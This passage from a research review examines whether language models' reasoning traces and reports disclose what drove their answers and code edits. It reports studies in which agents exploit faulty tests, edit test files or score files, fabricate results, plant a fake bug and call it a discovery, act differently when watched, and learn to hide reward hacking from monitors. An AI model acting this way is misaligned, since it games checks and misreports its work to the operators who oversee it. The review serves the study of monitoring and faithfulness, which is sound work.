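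Young repeated the experiment in 2026 with 12 open-weight models from nine families, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. Five of the six hints pointed to the target in text: a statement that a Stanford professor favours it, a claim that the model chose it in an earlier conversation, a metadata tag giving it as the answer, a note that the automated grader counts it as correct, and a message that someone obtained it from the answer key without authorization. The sixth reordered the options to put the target first. Young left the reordering out of the comparison because it changed the answer only 186 times and contains no text for a model to cite. The other five hints changed the answer 10,276 times, and the traces acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases.

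That is far above the figures from 2025, even for the same model. DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 74.8% in Young's experiment and 39% in the earlier one. Young suggests that his more explicit hints made disclosure more likely, that the provider may have updated the model, and that his judge accepted a wider range of statements as acknowledgement. Any of these could account for much of the gap, so a disclosure rate is specific to the model, the hints and the scoring method.

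Differences between models in Young's study are easier to interpret, because every model received the same hints. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of this variation. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

The kind of hint mattered about as much as the model. The table gives the rates under two methods of scoring.

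| Hint | Cases in which it changed the answer | Rate with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Rate with keywords, then a panel of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer in the metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
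| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Models disclosed the hint least often when it worked through social pressure and most often when using it would break a rule, according to the Claude judge's scores. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers's experiment on 445 logic puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If coding agents behave similarly, their traces will reveal least about the most common influences on an edit. A repository is full of helpful cues, such as a neighbouring function to imitate or the value a test expects, and using them breaks no rule.

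### What counts as a mention

The keyword method and the Claude judge differ by 12.9 percentage points overall and by 43.4 points when the hint is a professor's opinion. The keyword method first searches the trace for phrases such as "professor believes" and counts any match as disclosure. It sends only traces without a match to a panel of three models. The Claude judge decides whether the trace relies on the hint to reach its answer, and a passing mention is not enough.

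A trace might begin "the professor says B, but let me work it out", go through some chemistry and arrive at B. If the model would have chosen C without the hint, the professor's opinion drove the answer, but the trace presents it as irrelevant. The keyword method counts this trace as disclosure because it mentions the professor, but only a trace that presents the opinion as a driver should count. The large gap for the professor's opinion suggests that such traces are common.

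The stricter method therefore comes closer to the definition, but its error rate is unknown because Young compared the two classifiers with each other and did not check either against examples labelled by people. For sycophancy hints, which include the professor's opinion, agreement between classifiers fell as low as κ = 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The choice of classifier also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 with the keyword method, at 98.9%, and seventh with the Claude judge, at 68.3%.

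### The reasoning trace and the final answer

These rates describe the reasoning trace, which users of a commercial product may never see. Young searched the traces and the final answers separately for words connected with the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the traces and about 28.6% of the final answers. The figures were 93.0% and 0.0% for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, 97.8% and 3.0% for Step-3.5-Flash, and, at the other extreme, 99.3% and 79.9% for Qwen3.5-27B.

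Young concludes that the models recognize the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers, but the data support a weaker claim. The counts come from a keyword search, which the previous comparison shows to be lenient. Answers to multiple-choice questions can also be very short, and a model that gives a letter and one line of justification has omitted nearly everything in its trace, not only the hint. Still, Qwen3.5-27B shows that an answer can mention the hint. Whatever the reason for GPT-OSS-120B's omissions, a person who reads only its answers would learn nothing about cues that its traces mention over 90% of the time.

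### Incomplete or unfaithful?

An omission from the trace itself is harder to interpret. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint experiments misclassify incomplete traces as unfaithful. A model's computation runs in parallel across many components, and a trace has to compress it into a sequence of sentences. They say that some influences will be lost, but that what remains may still reflect how the model reached its answer.

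They first reproduced the usual result. With three small models, three sets of questions and three kinds of hint, at least 80% of the traces did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. They then ran other tests on these traces. Replacing a whole trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model with one kind of hint. They also adjusted a model's weights to make it unlearn one reasoning step at a time, and checked whether this changed the answer it gave without writing a trace. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces they could test contained a step whose unlearning changed that answer.

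This evidence does not contradict the hint experiments. It concerns causal faithfulness (whether the answer depends on the trace), and an answer can depend on a trace that omits the hint.

The researchers' next argument rests on sampling. If a trace omits the hint only because it is compressed, then a model that writes many traces for the same question should mention the hint in some of them. They drew 128 samples per question and kept the n that followed the hint. If c of these mention it, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one mention is

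faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor's opinion as the hint, this figure came close to 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B at k = 16. The other two small models stayed below 0.5. For hints in metadata, or hints that marked an option with black squares, larger values of k made little difference to any of the three.

Faithful@16 can be high even when the disclosure rate is low. If every trace had the same 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 traces would include at least one mention about 90% of the time, but someone who read a single trace would miss the hint 87% of the time. The operator of a coding agent normally has only one trace, the one that preceded the edit. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the metric doesn't merely pick out lucky samples, because random mentions should make all the curves rise similarly, and the curves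 for metadata and black squares are flat. But a very low chance of a mention also produces a flat curve. At 0.1% per trace, 16 traces would include a mention only 1.6% of the time.

### How an unmentioned hint can act through the reasoning

Their strongest evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, a method for dividing the effect of a cause into a part that passes through an intermediate step and a part that does not. Here the cause is the hint and the intermediate step is the trace. Let x be the question alone and xₕ the question with the hint. Let c be the trace the model writes without the hint, and cₕ the trace it writes with the hint but without mentioning it. The quantity p(prompt, trace) is the probability the model gives to the hinted answer after it has received that prompt and that trace. Zaman and Srivastava then compute two averages over all the questions:

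- direct effect = average of p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)
- indirect effect = average of p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability when the model sees the hint but continues from a trace written without it. The indirect effect is the change when the model continues from a trace written with the hint but no longer sees the hint itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with neither the hint nor its trace, 0.30 with the hint alone, and 0.45 with the trace alone. The direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.35, so the trace would carry much of the hint's influence even though the hint appears nowhere in it.

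With the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every set of questions. It was larger than the direct effect for Llama-3-8B on two of the sets, and smaller for Gemma on two. When the metadata contained the answer, the direct effect was generally larger, which fits a model that takes the answer from the metadata and then writes a justification. With black squares, more of the effect passed through the trace. The traces worked partly by making the other options less likely. For Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, meaning that the traces it wrote under that hint made the hinted answer less likely.

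All of these results rely on a language model to identify which traces mention the hint, and it did so with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. It missed more than two thirds of the real mentions, so some of the traces classified as silent must have named the hint. When the researchers repeated the tests with dots and unlearning on traces that contained none of the hint's words, their findings did not change. The error matters more for the mediation analysis, because a trace that says "the professor thinks it is B" would raise the probability of B.

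Even if the mediation results are right, they don't overturn the original finding that models often follow a cue their reasoning does not mention. A hint that changes the answer is also too important to count as a minor detail left out for brevity. But its absence from the written reasoning does not show that the reasoning played no part in the answer. The model may have written an argument for the hinted option because of the hint, and then chosen the option because of the argument.

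An operator who read the business-rule argument in the trace to learn why the model acted would still look for the cause in the company's pricing policy, although the cause was in the test file.

### Flawed tests in coding tasks

In a multiple-choice experiment, the researcher chooses which answer the cue favors, so a switch to that answer is easy to spot. A cue's effect on code is harder to spot because an edit can take many forms and the cue may affect only one line. Researchers who study code therefore often use tests or scorers with a known flaw. If an agent's function breaks its specification exactly as a faulty test requires, the test almost certainly drove that part of the edit. Exploiting such a flaw to get credit without doing the intended task is called reward hacking.

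Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models 20 small Python tasks. Each task came with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification, so no correct solution could pass all five. In one task, the function had to ignore case and punctuation when recognizing palindromes, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Ozer and Nti instructed the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, and told them that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never exploited the faulty test in 240 runs, and reported the contradiction in 238. The other five models exploited it in 467 of 600 runs, nearly always by changing the solution to fit the test and occasionally by editing the test file.

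Two language models then judged what the agents had written in those 467 runs. The table counts a statement only if both models found it.

| Model | Runs that exploited the test, of 120 | Reasoning recognized the conflict | Report explained it clearly | Reasoning recognized it, but the report was silent or misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 88% | 18% | 31% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 99% | 36% | 19% |
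| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 100% | 29% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 100% | 0% | 82% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 100% | 84% | 0% |

Overall, the models recognized the conflict in their reasoning in 97% of the runs and explained it clearly in their completion reports in 30%. In another 25%, they disclosed it partly, often in neutral terms such as "compatibility value", which indicate a special case but not that it breaks the specification. The reasoning figures for GPT-5.6 and Gemini are lower bounds because their providers return only summaries. The researchers designed this analysis after reading the transcripts, and GPT-5.6 Sol was both one of the judges and one of the models studied. These weaknesses are too small to explain the gap between reasoning and report, but they make the exact percentages less certain.

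Recognizing the conflict is also a looser standard than giving it as the reason for the edit. In 34% of the runs, the agent called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating, which leaves little doubt about why it wrote the code that way. In the other runs, the agent may note in its trace that the test and the specification disagree without stating which one it decided to follow.

Another condition is closer to a hint experiment on edits. In half of the runs, the prompt said that a human auditor would review every file change. Kimi K3 exploited the faulty test in 57 of 60 runs without this note and in 26 of 60 with it. GPT-5.6's rate fell from 97% to 75%, while the other models' rates hardly changed. So the note influenced two of the agents' edits. Ozer and Nti report that the reasoning considered whether anyone would notice in 72% of Kimi's exploiting runs and 26% of GPT-5.6's. But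 they don't report how often the reasoning credited the note in runs where it stopped the agent from exploiting the test.

In another set of runs, the researchers told the agent that the specification takes priority over a contradicting test and that it should report any conflict. None of the seven models then exploited the test in 280 runs. This suggests that uncertainty about whether to follow the specification or the test helped drive the earlier edits. If so, the researchers' term "cheating" is harsh for some of those edits, though not for a report that hides the conflict.

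### Test files changed without explanation

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested eight models on nine programming-contest problems whose checkers or test data were wrong. Some checkers rejected valid solutions because they accepted only one of several correct outputs. The models were run under five sets of instructions, for 1,800 runs in all. A concern about the tests appeared in the reasoning or code comments in 44.3% of runs, and in the submitted answer in 11.8%.

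Neither figure is a disclosure rate, since the denominator includes runs in which the agent never noticed the defect or was unaffected by it. A better comparison uses the 95 runs, from four of the five conditions, in which agents edited the test files. The submitted answer disclosed the edit in three of them. In 70 of the 95 runs the agent also solved the problem correctly, but only two of those answers mentioned the edit. In the other 68, an operator would have received working code with an unexplained change to the tests. Gomez also looked at the reasoning and comments in all 103 runs of this kind, including those from the fifth condition, and found that 66% expressed a concern about the tests, well above the disclosure rate for the answers. In the remaining third, the agent changed a test file and wrote nothing to suggest that it thought the tests were faulty. Two Gemini models made 85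 of the 95 edits, so the result is weak evidence about other models.

Gomez also gave some agents a tool for reporting defects. The agents used it in 16.4% of runs when they had only the tool and in 26.4% when they also had a written policy against gaming the tests. Of 154 reports, 153 named the actual defect. The agents evidently knew about the defects, and whether they told a reader depended partly on whether the set-up gave them a place to report and encouraged them to use it.

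Exploitation without any stated reason also occurs on longer tasks. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models from an earlier generation, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, on work that included searching logs and training small prediction models. Where the reasoning was visible, 72% of the runs with an exploit included an explicit rationale for it. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's trace included the fact that the checker looked only for three numbers in a report. The agent invented plausible numbers instead of training the prediction model, and described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". Its trace revealed the fabrication and the checker's influence, but presented the fabrication as a sensible way to save time. The other 28% of these runs had no rationale for the exploit, so someone monitoring only the reasoning would have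 missed it.

### From multiple-choice questions to edits

In the coding experiments, models that adapted their code to a faulty test nearly always wrote about the conflict in their reasoning, whereas in the first hint experiments Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint only a quarter of the time. The difference in tasks may explain much of this gap. A hint gives the model an answer it can use without further work. With a faulty test, the agent must first see the test fail and then work out what would satisfy it, and models need written reasoning for that kind of multi-step problem. The conflict is also easy to notice, because the harness prints the failure in the agent's prompt.

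Most influences on real edits are less conspicuous than a failing test. An agent may copy an error-handling pattern from the file it happened to open first, or choose a library because an example in the documentation used it. Nothing fails, so the model doesn't have to write about the choice. These cues are more like the hints in multiple-choice questions, so the 97% from Ozer and Nti's study is a poor guide to them.

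The multiple-choice rates also may not transfer to coding. A question has one short answer that either matches the hint or does not, while a patch may combine ten influences, and a trace that mentions nine of them is mostly informative. The coding studies have a different limitation because they start from exploits that the researchers could detect. The researchers identified the influence from the finished code and logs, without rerunning each agent with a repaired test. Gomez included problems with correct checkers, where reward hacking was close to zero. This supports the assumption that the defects caused the behaviour in general, but does not establish that they did in every run.

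### How training changes disclosure

New models can disclose more or less than earlier ones as developers change how they train them. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning less useful for overseeing what the model does.

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring program rewards some of the attempts, and an update to the weights makes similar attempts more likely. If the score depends only on the outcome, such as whether the tests pass, it is the same whether or not the model discloses what drove its output. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that such training increased disclosure only modestly and that the gains soon levelled off. When the training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they learned to use the hints but mentioned them in less than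 2% of cases. The exploit in that experiment was following a hint rather than tampering with code.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, observed a similar result on code. They gave Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters a faulty program and a set of visible tests, and rewarded them for code that passed those tests. A model could repair the program or write a lookup table, which returns the expected output for each test input and fails on anything else. As the 4-billion-parameter model trained, its pass rate on visible tests rose to nearly 100%, while its rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. Lookup tables became more common, but the reasoning almost never revealed them. A model could analyse the bug in its reasoning and still submit code containing a lookup table.

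This is far from Ozer and Nti's 97%, but the two studies differ in several ways. The Gemma models are much smaller, they answered in a single step without running the tests, and their training had repeatedly rewarded the lookup table. A model may not need written reasoning to follow a habit it learned in training. That would also explain why models trained to exploit hints said so little about them.

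Outcome-based training can reduce disclosure even when the training tasks give the model nothing to exploit. Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary mathematics problems and planted wrong hints only in the evaluation. As training went on, the model became less likely to mention a hint that it followed. Chen and colleagues found small gains in disclosure, so outcome-based training does not always reduce it. But neither study suggests that such training reliably produces disclosure.

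Developers could instead reward or penalize the reasoning text. If they penalize traces that describe an exploit, a model can avoid the penalty without giving up the exploit, by no longer writing about it. Ozer and Nti cite work by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which models learned to hide reward hacking from monitors that read their reasoning. Developers could also reward disclosure. Jia and colleagues describe a method by Hase and Potts (2026) that rewards traces that help a second model predict what the first will do on altered inputs. Turpin and colleagues (2025) proposed training models to state when they are exploiting a flaw. Zaman and Srivastava consider it unclear how far that training generalizes, because the evaluation closely resembled the training data. They also worry that rewarding mentions of planted hints would teach models to mention hints rather than to describe their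 reasoning.

Jia and colleagues define faithfulness by how information travels from the prompt P through the chain of thought C to the answer A, without judging the text itself. One of their conditions is completeness, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, which means that once the chain of thought is known, the prompt should add almost no information about the answer. A hint that changes the answer without appearing in the chain of thought violates this condition. They keep the reward for correct outcomes but alter the weight updates so that the model learns less from direct connections between prompt and answer. In one version, CoT Gradient, only the positions of the reasoning text contribute directly to the weight updates. Another version prevents the answer from drawing directly on the prompt while the update is computed.

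On the code-repair task, three of the four methods greatly increased the share of lookup-table solutions whose reasoning also contained the table, and CoT Gradient was the most stable. The fourth method, which blocked only the learning signal along the direct connections, did no better than ordinary training. In the mathematics experiment, the model trained with CoT Gradient followed wrong hints about as often as the ordinarily trained model, but it continued to mention them. It solved problems that had no hints equally well.

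None of the methods stopped the models from writing lookup tables. They made the exploit easier to find for someone reading the traces, but they didn't improve the code. The main measure on this task is also narrow, because it records only whether code for a lookup table appears in the reasoning. A model could draft the table there without saying that it chose one because only the visible tests counted.

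The completeness condition may also not suit a coding agent. A program that fixes one function can restate most of what matters in its trace, but an agent that edits a large repository has to copy names, types and formatting from files in its prompt, and a trace that contained all of them would be unreadable. Some information therefore has to pass directly from the prompt to the edit, and a training method for agents would have to distinguish a copied variable name from a copied test answer.

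## What measurements inside the model show about stated reasons

If a cue changes an edit without appearing in the reasoning trace, it must still act through the model's internal computation. Researchers who have the model's weights can record that computation. For each token, the model passes a long list of numbers, called activations, through a series of layers. Each layer adjusts the list, and the final version determines which token the model is likely to write next. The activations have no labels, so it is hard to work out what they represent and which of them affected the output.

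### Probes, attribution graphs and interventions

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations. In the discount example, a researcher could run the agent many times with a test that expects 50 and many times with one that expects 40, then train a probe to tell the two sets of activations apart. If the probe succeeds on new runs, the activations contain information about the expected value. But that would probably be true of any model that had read the test file, including one that took its cap from a learned convention, so the probe's success doesn't show that the model used the expected value.

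Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed attribution graphs to explain simple behaviours of an 18-layer model. The method breaks activations down into features, the patterns that researchers have matched to concepts, and estimates how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. The resulting graph shows the paths from the prompt to one output token. Because the graph simplifies the computation, researchers treat it as a hypothesis. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers drew these graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, and checked them by suppressing, activating or swapping features in the model itself to see whether the effects matched what the graphs predicted.

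Changing an activation and watching the output is the most direct test of whether a model uses what that activation represents, and it doesn't require a graph. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. When researchers replaced the internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the model answered 6. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the model must have worked it out internally and then used it. However, a large enough change to the activations may disrupt the model whatever they represent, so a good experiment includes a random change of the same size for comparison.

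### How a model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku provides the best-known example of a model's explanation differing from its traced computation. When the model has to add 36 and 59 and answer at once, two paths run in parallel. One uses approximate sizes to estimate a sum of around 92, and the other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Later layers combine these results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, a procedure that does not appear in the traced computation.

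Many unfaithful explanations suggest a motive. For example, an agent that adapts its code to a faulty test may leave this out of its report because the report looks better without it. That motive is absent here, since the model's answer is right and the method it describes is sound and also gives 95. The model most likely learned to explain addition separately from learning to add. It learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and it learned to add through changes to its weights that made its answers more accurate. Neither process required the explanation to match the computation. In the terms used earlier, the explanation is plausible and would serve as a justification, but it is not faithful.

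Two studies of other models also found methods unlike the one taught in schools. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and proposed that the models add by combining the helices for the two numbers. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), models that write a sum from left to right look only one digit ahead for a carry. In 445 + 357, for instance, the carry from the last digits raises the sum of the middle digits from 9 to 10, which changes the first digit of the answer from 7 to 8. A model that looks only one digit ahead can miss this, but one that worked from right to left would not. The two studies' accounts also differ from each other, so the two paths in Haiku may not be how every model adds.

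The case is limited evidence about reasoning traces, because the model wrote its explanation after the answer. But even when a model writes its explanation first, it may already have decided on the answer. A reader's comment on *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's post about the same research, describes another math example from it, in which the model decides what number the calculation should reach and then finds steps that lead there. The agent in the discount example would be doing the same if it took 0.5 from the test and then wrote an argument about business rules.

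### When the answer forms

Experiments that forced models to answer early found that the models often settle on an answer well before their written reasoning ends. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for the same pattern in activations. They gave nine open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters seven sets of problems in areas such as mathematics, logic, planning and science. They split each reasoning trace into steps and read the activations at the end of each step with the logit lens, a technique that converts an intermediate layer's activations into words as if they came from the last layer. They counted the model as committed to the correct answer if that answer had a probability above 0.3. They called a step aligned if the model had committed and the answer had already appeared in the text, or if neither had happened.

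Suppose a trace has ten steps, the model commits to an answer at step 3, and that answer first appears in the text at step 8. Steps 3 to 7 are mismatches, so the alignment is 50%. Alignment averaged 61.9% across all the models and problems. The type of problem mattered more than the model. Alignment was 91.4% for Llama 3.1 8B on one set of logic problems and 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a set of planning problems.

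The researchers sorted 168,302 mismatch events into five overlapping categories. The largest, "confabulated" continuation, accounted for 58.0% of events. In these, the trace continues but the probability of the answer hardly changes. Two tests suggest that many of these steps had little effect on the answer. Replacing their text left accuracy almost unchanged, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting a trace short at such a step gave an accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random step.

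The 61.9% is still only a rough measure of early commitment, because it tracks only the correct answer. If a model settles on a wrong answer from the start and neither its activations nor its text ever indicate the right one, every step counts as aligned. The label "confabulated" also implies more than the data support. Li and colleagues define premature convergence separately, as settling on the answer at least two steps before stating it, and they report that 85% of the confabulated events occurred without it. Readers therefore can't treat the 58.0% as the share of mismatches in which the model had settled on its answer early and was writing for show.

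To check that the activations they read affected the output, the researchers changed them with the formula

h̃ = h − α(h · d)d,

where h is the list of activations, d is the direction that represents the answer, and α is the strength of the change. With α = 1, this removes the part of h that points towards the answer. With α = 10, it replaces that part with one nine times as large in the opposite direction. They tried strengths of 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported whichever had the largest effect. In one set of 20 planning problems, the change made a 32-billion-parameter model switch between right and wrong answers 55% of the time. This is good evidence that the direction matters, but some of the effect may come from pushing the model away from the answer rather than from removing its commitment.

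The same model solved 98.3% of the planning problems with an alignment of 32.9%, so a model can do very good work while its trace is a poor guide to when it decided. However, none of the problems involved editing code, and most edits, unlike the 0.5 in the discount cap, have no single answer whose probability researchers could track.

### Why detectors of unfaithful reasoning fail

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) tested several automatic detectors of unfaithful reasoning on FaithCoT-Bench, a collection in which people have labelled reasoning traces from four models as faithful or unfaithful. The paper measures success by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random unfaithful trace higher than a random faithful one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

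Of the 340 unfaithful traces, 233 ended in a wrong answer, so predicting unfaithfulness only from whether the answer was wrong gave an AUROC of about 0.70. No automatic measure did better, whether it deleted steps or checked that each step followed from the ones before. GPT-4o-mini, a language model that read the traces, reached 0.78.

| Detector | Traces with right answers | Traces with wrong answers |
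|---|---|---|
| Best automatic measures of the text and answer | 0.63 to 0.67 | No better than chance |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations | Not significant | 0.67 |
| Probe on Qwen-2.5-7B's activations | 0.70 | Not significant |

The step-deletion measure, which treats reasoning as faithful if removing a step changes the answer, did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.35. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved a problem can work out the answer again without the missing step, while an argument constructed to reach a particular answer no longer leads there once a step is removed. This is another reason not to take an unchanged answer as proof that the reasoning played no part in producing it.

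The probes have a different problem, as they often fail on traces unlike those they were trained on. Probes trained on traces with wrong answers did not work on traces with right answers, and vice versa. The researchers also told seven models to justify a given answer. Probes could distinguish these staged rationalizations from real solutions in every model, but in the two models where the researchers could make the comparison, the same probes did not detect the benchmark's unfaithful traces. Probes trained on traces where a hint had changed the answer sometimes did detect them, though the result for Llama was only 0.62, and the result for Qwen depended on which problems the training traces came from. A detector trained on staged examples may therefore miss unfaithful traces that were not staged.

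All these comparisons depend on human labels, and people cannot reliably judge faithfulness by reading. The annotators may have labeled some traces unfaithful because the arguments were bad, which would explain why so many of those traces had wrong answers and why another reader of the text agreed with the annotators most. The traces with hints avoid this problem because their labels depend on what the hint did. Deleting steps gave results in the wrong direction on those traces too. But the model solved 59% of the same questions when asked again without the hint, so the hint may not have been responsible for many of the answers.

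### What a model can put into words

The addition case leaves open whether models are unable to report most of what happens inside them or only some of it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this with a tool they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each token in the model's vocabulary, it finds the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to write that token, either now or later. At each layer ℓ, they compute

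J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

where h_ℓ,t is the activations at that layer and position t in the text, and h_final,t′ is the activations in the last layer at the same or a later position t′. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first alters the second. Averaging over a thousand texts removes what is peculiar to any one of them and leaves the model's general tendency to put a given state into words. Multiplying new activations by J_ℓ, and then converting the result to words in the model's usual way, gives a ranked list of words.

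In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high on the list just before the model wrote it, and when they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, the model wrote "Rugby". They then split the internal representations of many concepts into the part the J-lens captures, which they call the J-space, and the rest. The J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. The model's reports seem to come from a small part of what it represents.

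In two further experiments, the model read passages with an obvious language or a particular line length, and it needed that information for several tasks. The researchers swapped the language or the length in the J-space.

| Task | In the J-space? | Did the swap change the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Yes | Yes |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Yes | Yes |
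| Continue the passage | Yes | No |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | No |
| State the length of a line | Yes | Yes |
| Give the first letter of that number | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the text with line breaks in the right places | No | No |

When the model continued a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was in its J-space, but the model kept writing in Spanish even after "Spanish" was replaced there with "French". The information was present but not used, at least not in that form. Line breaking is more like the addition case. The model must track line length to break lines correctly, but it does so outside the J-space. If someone asks for the length, the number appears in the J-space.

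Coding agents have many habits that may work in the same way, such as matching a file's indentation or adding an error check after a certain kind of call. If so, an agent asked why it added a check could give a sensible reason without any access to what produced the check. Gurnee and colleagues didn't test coding habits, so this is an extrapolation. If it holds, some omissions from a rationale are not concealment, because the missing cause was never in a form the model could report. A correct answer to a later question also doesn't prove that the model has access to the original cause. A model that correctly states the length of a line may have measured it again, since the text is still in the prompt.

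The study also gives some evidence that models use their written reasoning. When the researchers suppressed the most active J-space directions across many layers, the model could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero on questions that required an intermediate step it didn't write out. Its performance on school mathematics dropped much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The written steps apparently held information that the model would otherwise have had to keep in the J-space. This fits the earlier evidence that agents depend on their reasoning when a task is hard to do in one go.

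The J-lens has directions only for single tokens, so a concept such as "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and other concepts may not appear at all. Swapping an intermediate concept redirected Sonnet 4.5's answer in only 70% of two-step questions. The models were Anthropic's own, although Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) mentions that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

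### Readings from coding sessions

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the J-lens to sessions from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one Claude Code session, the model failed to find a bug in an operating system kernel and decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. The word "panic" appeared in the readout at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" appeared as it wrote "add", before its text contained any word related to deception. In another session, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. "Manipulation" appeared while it typed the false values, and "realistic" appeared in the sentence where it decided on the edit. Anthropic says the readout reveals the model's intentions.

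The readings are suggestive, but they are weaker evidence than the spider example because the researchers report no interventions on these sessions. "Manipulation" could reflect a plan to deceive, a recognition that the edit was improper, or a neutral description of changing data. The sessions are also selected examples, and it is unclear how strong the evidence is without knowing how often such words appear when an agent is working honestly.

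Another reason for caution is that a readout can indicate a model's general disposition without showing what drove a particular edit. Researchers asked a model that had learned to exploit flaws in coding tasks for a function to validate credit card numbers. Its readout at the start of the response included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". Over 40 coding prompts, a version without that training showed almost no such words, so the readout distinguished the two models very well. But the request for a validator came with no test to exploit, so the words did not explain that piece of code, though an auditor would certainly want to know about the disposition they indicated.

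The evidence is stronger for how agents report their work. The researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 27 long transcripts, presented as its own history, in which an agent had failed to find a bug and had planted one in the source code. They then asked for a short progress summary. A grader scored each summary from 0 (openly admits the fabrication) to 1 (presents the bug as real), and the average was 0.25. After they trained the model to write about its principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask, the average fell to 0.07, although no one interrupted it in the test. Suppressing the J-lens directions for 176 words connected with ethics and reflection raised the trained model's average to 0.22, while the same suppression left the original model at 0.25. These internal states therefore affected whether the summary disclosed what had happened. The experiment doesn't explain why an agent would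 plant a bug.

### From one token to a whole patch

None of these studies traces a patch back through a complete run. The addition graph explains one number in response to a short prompt. A patch can be a hundred lines long, and the model computes every token in it from a prompt that already contains files, test results and its own earlier text. A feature that is active early in a run may also affect the edit indirectly, by leading the agent to open one file rather than another, whose contents then shape the edit. A graph of the final step would start from a prompt that already contained the file, so it would not show why the agent opened it.

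The J-lens is easier to use on long sessions because it takes little computation, but it outputs only a list of words, not the relations between them. If "test", "fifty" and "cap" appeared while the agent wrote the discount code, the list would not show whether the agent had derived the cap from the test or chosen the cap first and then checked it against the test.

A more realistic goal is to explain one important token. In the discount example, researchers could stop the run just before the agent writes 0.5 and draw an attribution graph for that number. They could then suppress the features for the test's expected value and those for the learned convention, separately and together. This might solve the problem of two sufficient causes, because the graph describes the run as it happened and could show that the convention was only a fallback.

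For most suspected causes, changing the test or the issue and running the agent again is simpler than taking measurements inside the model. Internal measurements are most useful when the suspected cause is a habit from training. They require the model's weights, so only the developer can take them for most commercial agents.

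## How raw reasoning becomes the text an operator sees

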